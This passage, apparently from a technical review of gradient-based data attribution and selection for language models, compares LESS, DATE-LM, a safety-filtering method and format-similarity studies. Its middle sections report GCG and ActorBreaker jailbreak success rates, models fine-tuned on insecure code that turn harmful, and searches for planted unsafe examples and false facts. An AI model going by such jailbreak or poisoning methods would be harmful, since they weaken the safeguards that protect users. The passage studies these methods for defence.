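Neither gradient method beat random selection on any of the three tasks, although they used about 11 times as much total compute. Using one checkpoint instead of four may partly explain this, but Xia and colleagues still gained almost two points with one checkpoint. Llama 3.1 also starts from much higher scores, so it may gain less from well-selected data.

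DATE-LM includes a pretraining test that suits gradient similarity better in theory. The researchers took gradients from a 1-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, used them to select 100,000 of a million web documents, and trained that model on the selection for 200 steps. From the later of two starting points, the model averaged 50.26% accuracy on seven benchmarks with data selected by gradient cosine, against 49.83% with randomly selected data. Repeated runs differed by at most about 0.1 points, so the gain is probably real. But selecting with BM25 also gave 50.26%, and selecting with a classifier that rates documents for educational value gave 50.63%.

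Part of the explanation may be that lower loss doesn't always mean better answers. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, ranked candidates by LESS's normalised warm-up gradients, divided the ranking into ten groups, and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. Training on groups closer to the target examples led to lower loss on those examples. Rankings based on hidden states or text embeddings did not show this pattern consistently.

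However, the closest group by text embeddings gave better task results than LESS's closest group on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss. So gradient similarity predicted the loss of whole groups well, as its derivation implies, but predicted accuracy much less reliably. Random selection also often caught up as the number of selected examples grew from 500 towards 10,000.

### Removing data that weakens safety

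Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can make a model easier to jailbreak, even if none of the examples looks harmful. *Follow the Gradient* searches Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples, for the ones responsible. Its target set is 43,469 unsafe answers from the SafeRLHF dataset. The gradients come only from the last four blocks of layers in Qwen3 0.6B, a small model that the researchers had not fine-tuned on Tulu 3. Computing them took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

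The researchers grouped the unsafe answers into clusters, compared each training example's gradient with the clusters' average gradients, and removed the 20% of examples with the highest similarity. They scored similarity with a dot product, although they also describe a normalised version for the clustering.

They began with LoRIF, whose score is a gradient dot product plus a curvature correction, and dropped the correction because they needed only a ranking. That reason is weak because a curvature correction can change the ranking, as it did in the earlier example with one steep and one flat direction. A better reason to use the simpler score is that the filtering worked when they retrained the model.

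They fine-tuned four models on the remaining data, with three random seeds each. The comparisons were training on everything, removing a random 20%, removing the 20% that a language-model judge rated least safe, and an older gradient filter. The older filter takes an example's gradient product with harmful answers and subtracts its product with safe ones. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks with GCG, which adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request:

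| Model | All data | Random | Judge | Older gradient filter | New gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The new filter did best on every model, with standard errors of at most 2.6 points. Compared with training on all the data, it also lowered the success rate of ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, by 3 to 7 points. Results on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and medicine mostly stayed close to those of models trained on unfiltered data. Gradients from one small Qwen model also worked for Llama and Olmo, so the ranking must reflect something about the data that matters to many models. The ranking is therefore useful for filtering, but it isn't an attribution for any particular model.

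A second experiment is closer to the usual use of Grad-Dot because it takes gradients from final models. It used two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code, after which the models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. It tested whether 6,000 insecure code examples had gradients more similar to those of the harmful answers than 6,000 matching secure examples did. A random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time in the Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in the Qwen model. Before the fine-tuning, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%.

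This comparison is confounded because the models had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, which alone could make the gradients of the two sets differ. The ranking was also fragile. When the researchers scored the code with the Qwen model but used the Mistral model's harmful answers as queries, the figure fell from 60.4% to 24.7%, so secure code usually scored higher.

### Finding unsafe examples and false facts

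DATE-LM tests Grad-Dot itself on two searches, using gradients from the final fine-tuned model. In one, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and used 10 to 30 similar unsafe examples as queries. They ran this search with three sets of unsafe examples, then repeated it after adding about 100 safe refusals of harmful requests to the harmless data. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where a random ranking would score below 0.01.

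The other search used models trained on false facts, such as "Canada" in place of the correct answer "Italy" in half of the relevant training examples. The score is the share of the responsible examples in the top 50.

| Method | Unsafe, 1B | Unsafe with refusals, 1B | False facts, 1B | Unsafe, 8B | Unsafe with refusals, 8B | False facts, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
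| Grad-Cos | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Hidden-state cosine | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 | – | 0.83 | 0.82 | – |
| BM25 | – | – | 0.24 | – | – | 0.31 |

(The two sizes are Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. WildGuard's results don't depend on the fine-tuned model.)

Grad-Dot did worse than both cosine scores in every column, and on the larger model it found fewer of the false facts' sources than BM25 did. Retraining gave consistent results. As queries, Jiao and colleagues used questions that the model had answered falsely in all five test runs. They removed each method's top ten examples for each false fact and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B again. The model still gave the false answer 32.5% of the time with Grad-Dot's examples removed, 27.3% with BM25's and 1.0% with Grad-Cos's.

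The averages for unsafe data hide large differences between datasets. On the 1B Llama model, Grad-Dot scored a perfect 1.00 at finding examples from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests in a very regular style. The score fell to 0.37 when the harmless data included refusals of similar requests. Grad-Dot's rankings had apparently depended more on the style of the examples than on the harm in them.

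The choice of query mattered even more. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, Grad-Dot scored 0.999 on JailbreakBench when the queries were the dataset's own answers, but 0.004, no better than chance, when they were unsafe answers the model had written. An investigator who starts from something a model has said would be using the second kind of query.

### Answer format and subject matter

Xia and colleagues believed that LESS finds examples that require the same kind of reasoning as the target. In one of their examples, the query is a Bengali question about when Bengal was divided. BM25 and hidden-state similarity return Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, while LESS returns an English question about quantum computers that, like the query, comes with a passage to read. But the two questions also have the same kind of answer, which is just a year.

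Real datasets rarely separate format from task, so Kim and colleagues combined each of five benchmarks with each of seven answer formats to make 35 datasets. They took 64 examples from each and computed gradients only for the answer tokens, leaving out the parameters tied directly to vocabulary. To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine similarities of the gradients over all pairs of examples, one from each dataset.

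Some datasets have noisier gradients than others, which lowers their cosines with every dataset. To correct for this, Kim and colleagues divided the average cosine between two datasets by the geometric mean of their internal similarities. If the average cosine is 0.08 between two datasets and 0.2 within each, the corrected value is 0.08/√(0.2 × 0.2) = 0.4.

That is about the same as the value for different tasks with the same type of answer. The value for the same task with different types of answer was near zero, no higher than for datasets that shared neither. On this measure, nearly all of the similarity between datasets depends on the type of answer, and a shared task adds almost nothing once that type differs. The pattern held in base and instruction-tuned models from four families, and at checkpoints throughout pretraining, so using the final model neither causes the problem nor avoids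 it.

But these are averages over thousands of pairs, and a ranking depends on its highest scores. Two examples about the same fact might still have unusually similar gradients, even if two random mathematics questions don't. The answers were also very short, and the gradient for a single letter B can carry little information about subject matter. The results therefore don't rule out finding relevant content, but format can easily outweigh content in a ranking. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) similarly reports that gradient-based selections are not robust to changes in how the data expresses the same thing. Anyone searching for content should at least compare candidates in the same format.

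Kim and colleagues found the same preference in the selections that Xia and colleagues had released. In the MMLU selection, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common as in the pool, but this only raised their share from 0.9% to just over 3%. The share of long answers changed more, falling from 68% to about 14%. In the TydiQA selection, short answers were 1.9 times as common as in the pool.

Matching the target's format may be part of why LESS works. Kim and colleagues accept that examples in that format often improve benchmark scores. They dispute only the claim that the gradients identify skills.

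### Useful selections from unreliable scores

A successful selection doesn't prove that the scores behind it are right, because a selection averages over thousands of examples and even weak scores can improve that average. Suppose a score has a correlation of only 0.3 with how useful each example is, and both follow a normal distribution. The top 5% by score will be about 0.6 standard deviations more useful than average, which is a dependable advantage across 10,000 examples. But about a quarter of the selected examples will be less useful than average, and only about one in seven will belong to the true top 5%.

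Similarity between batches can be just as misleading, because a selected batch's gradient can closely match a target when hardly any of its examples' gradients do. *LESSER* (2026), which selects data using gradients from the output layer, reports a median cosine of 0.81 between the gradients of two random batches of 128 examples. If all the examples' gradients have the same length, an average cosine of just 0.03 between them is enough to produce that batch similarity, because averaging keeps the small part they share and cancels most of the rest.

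The safety filter shows that a selection can be useful overall even when some individual scores are misleading. One of the examples it removed was a plain refusal of an illegal request, which is unlikely to cause unsafe behaviour. Removing 40% of the data instead of 20% also raised the attack success rate on Llama 3.2 1B from 30.3% to 39.0%, slightly above the rate with no filtering. The second fifth of the ranking probably contained many examples that protected the model, although the smaller dataset may also have contributed to the increase.

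Examples with accurate individual scores can still make a poor training set, so a failed selection doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. Xia and colleagues point out that two copies of a useful example get the same high score, but the second adds little once the model has trained on the first.
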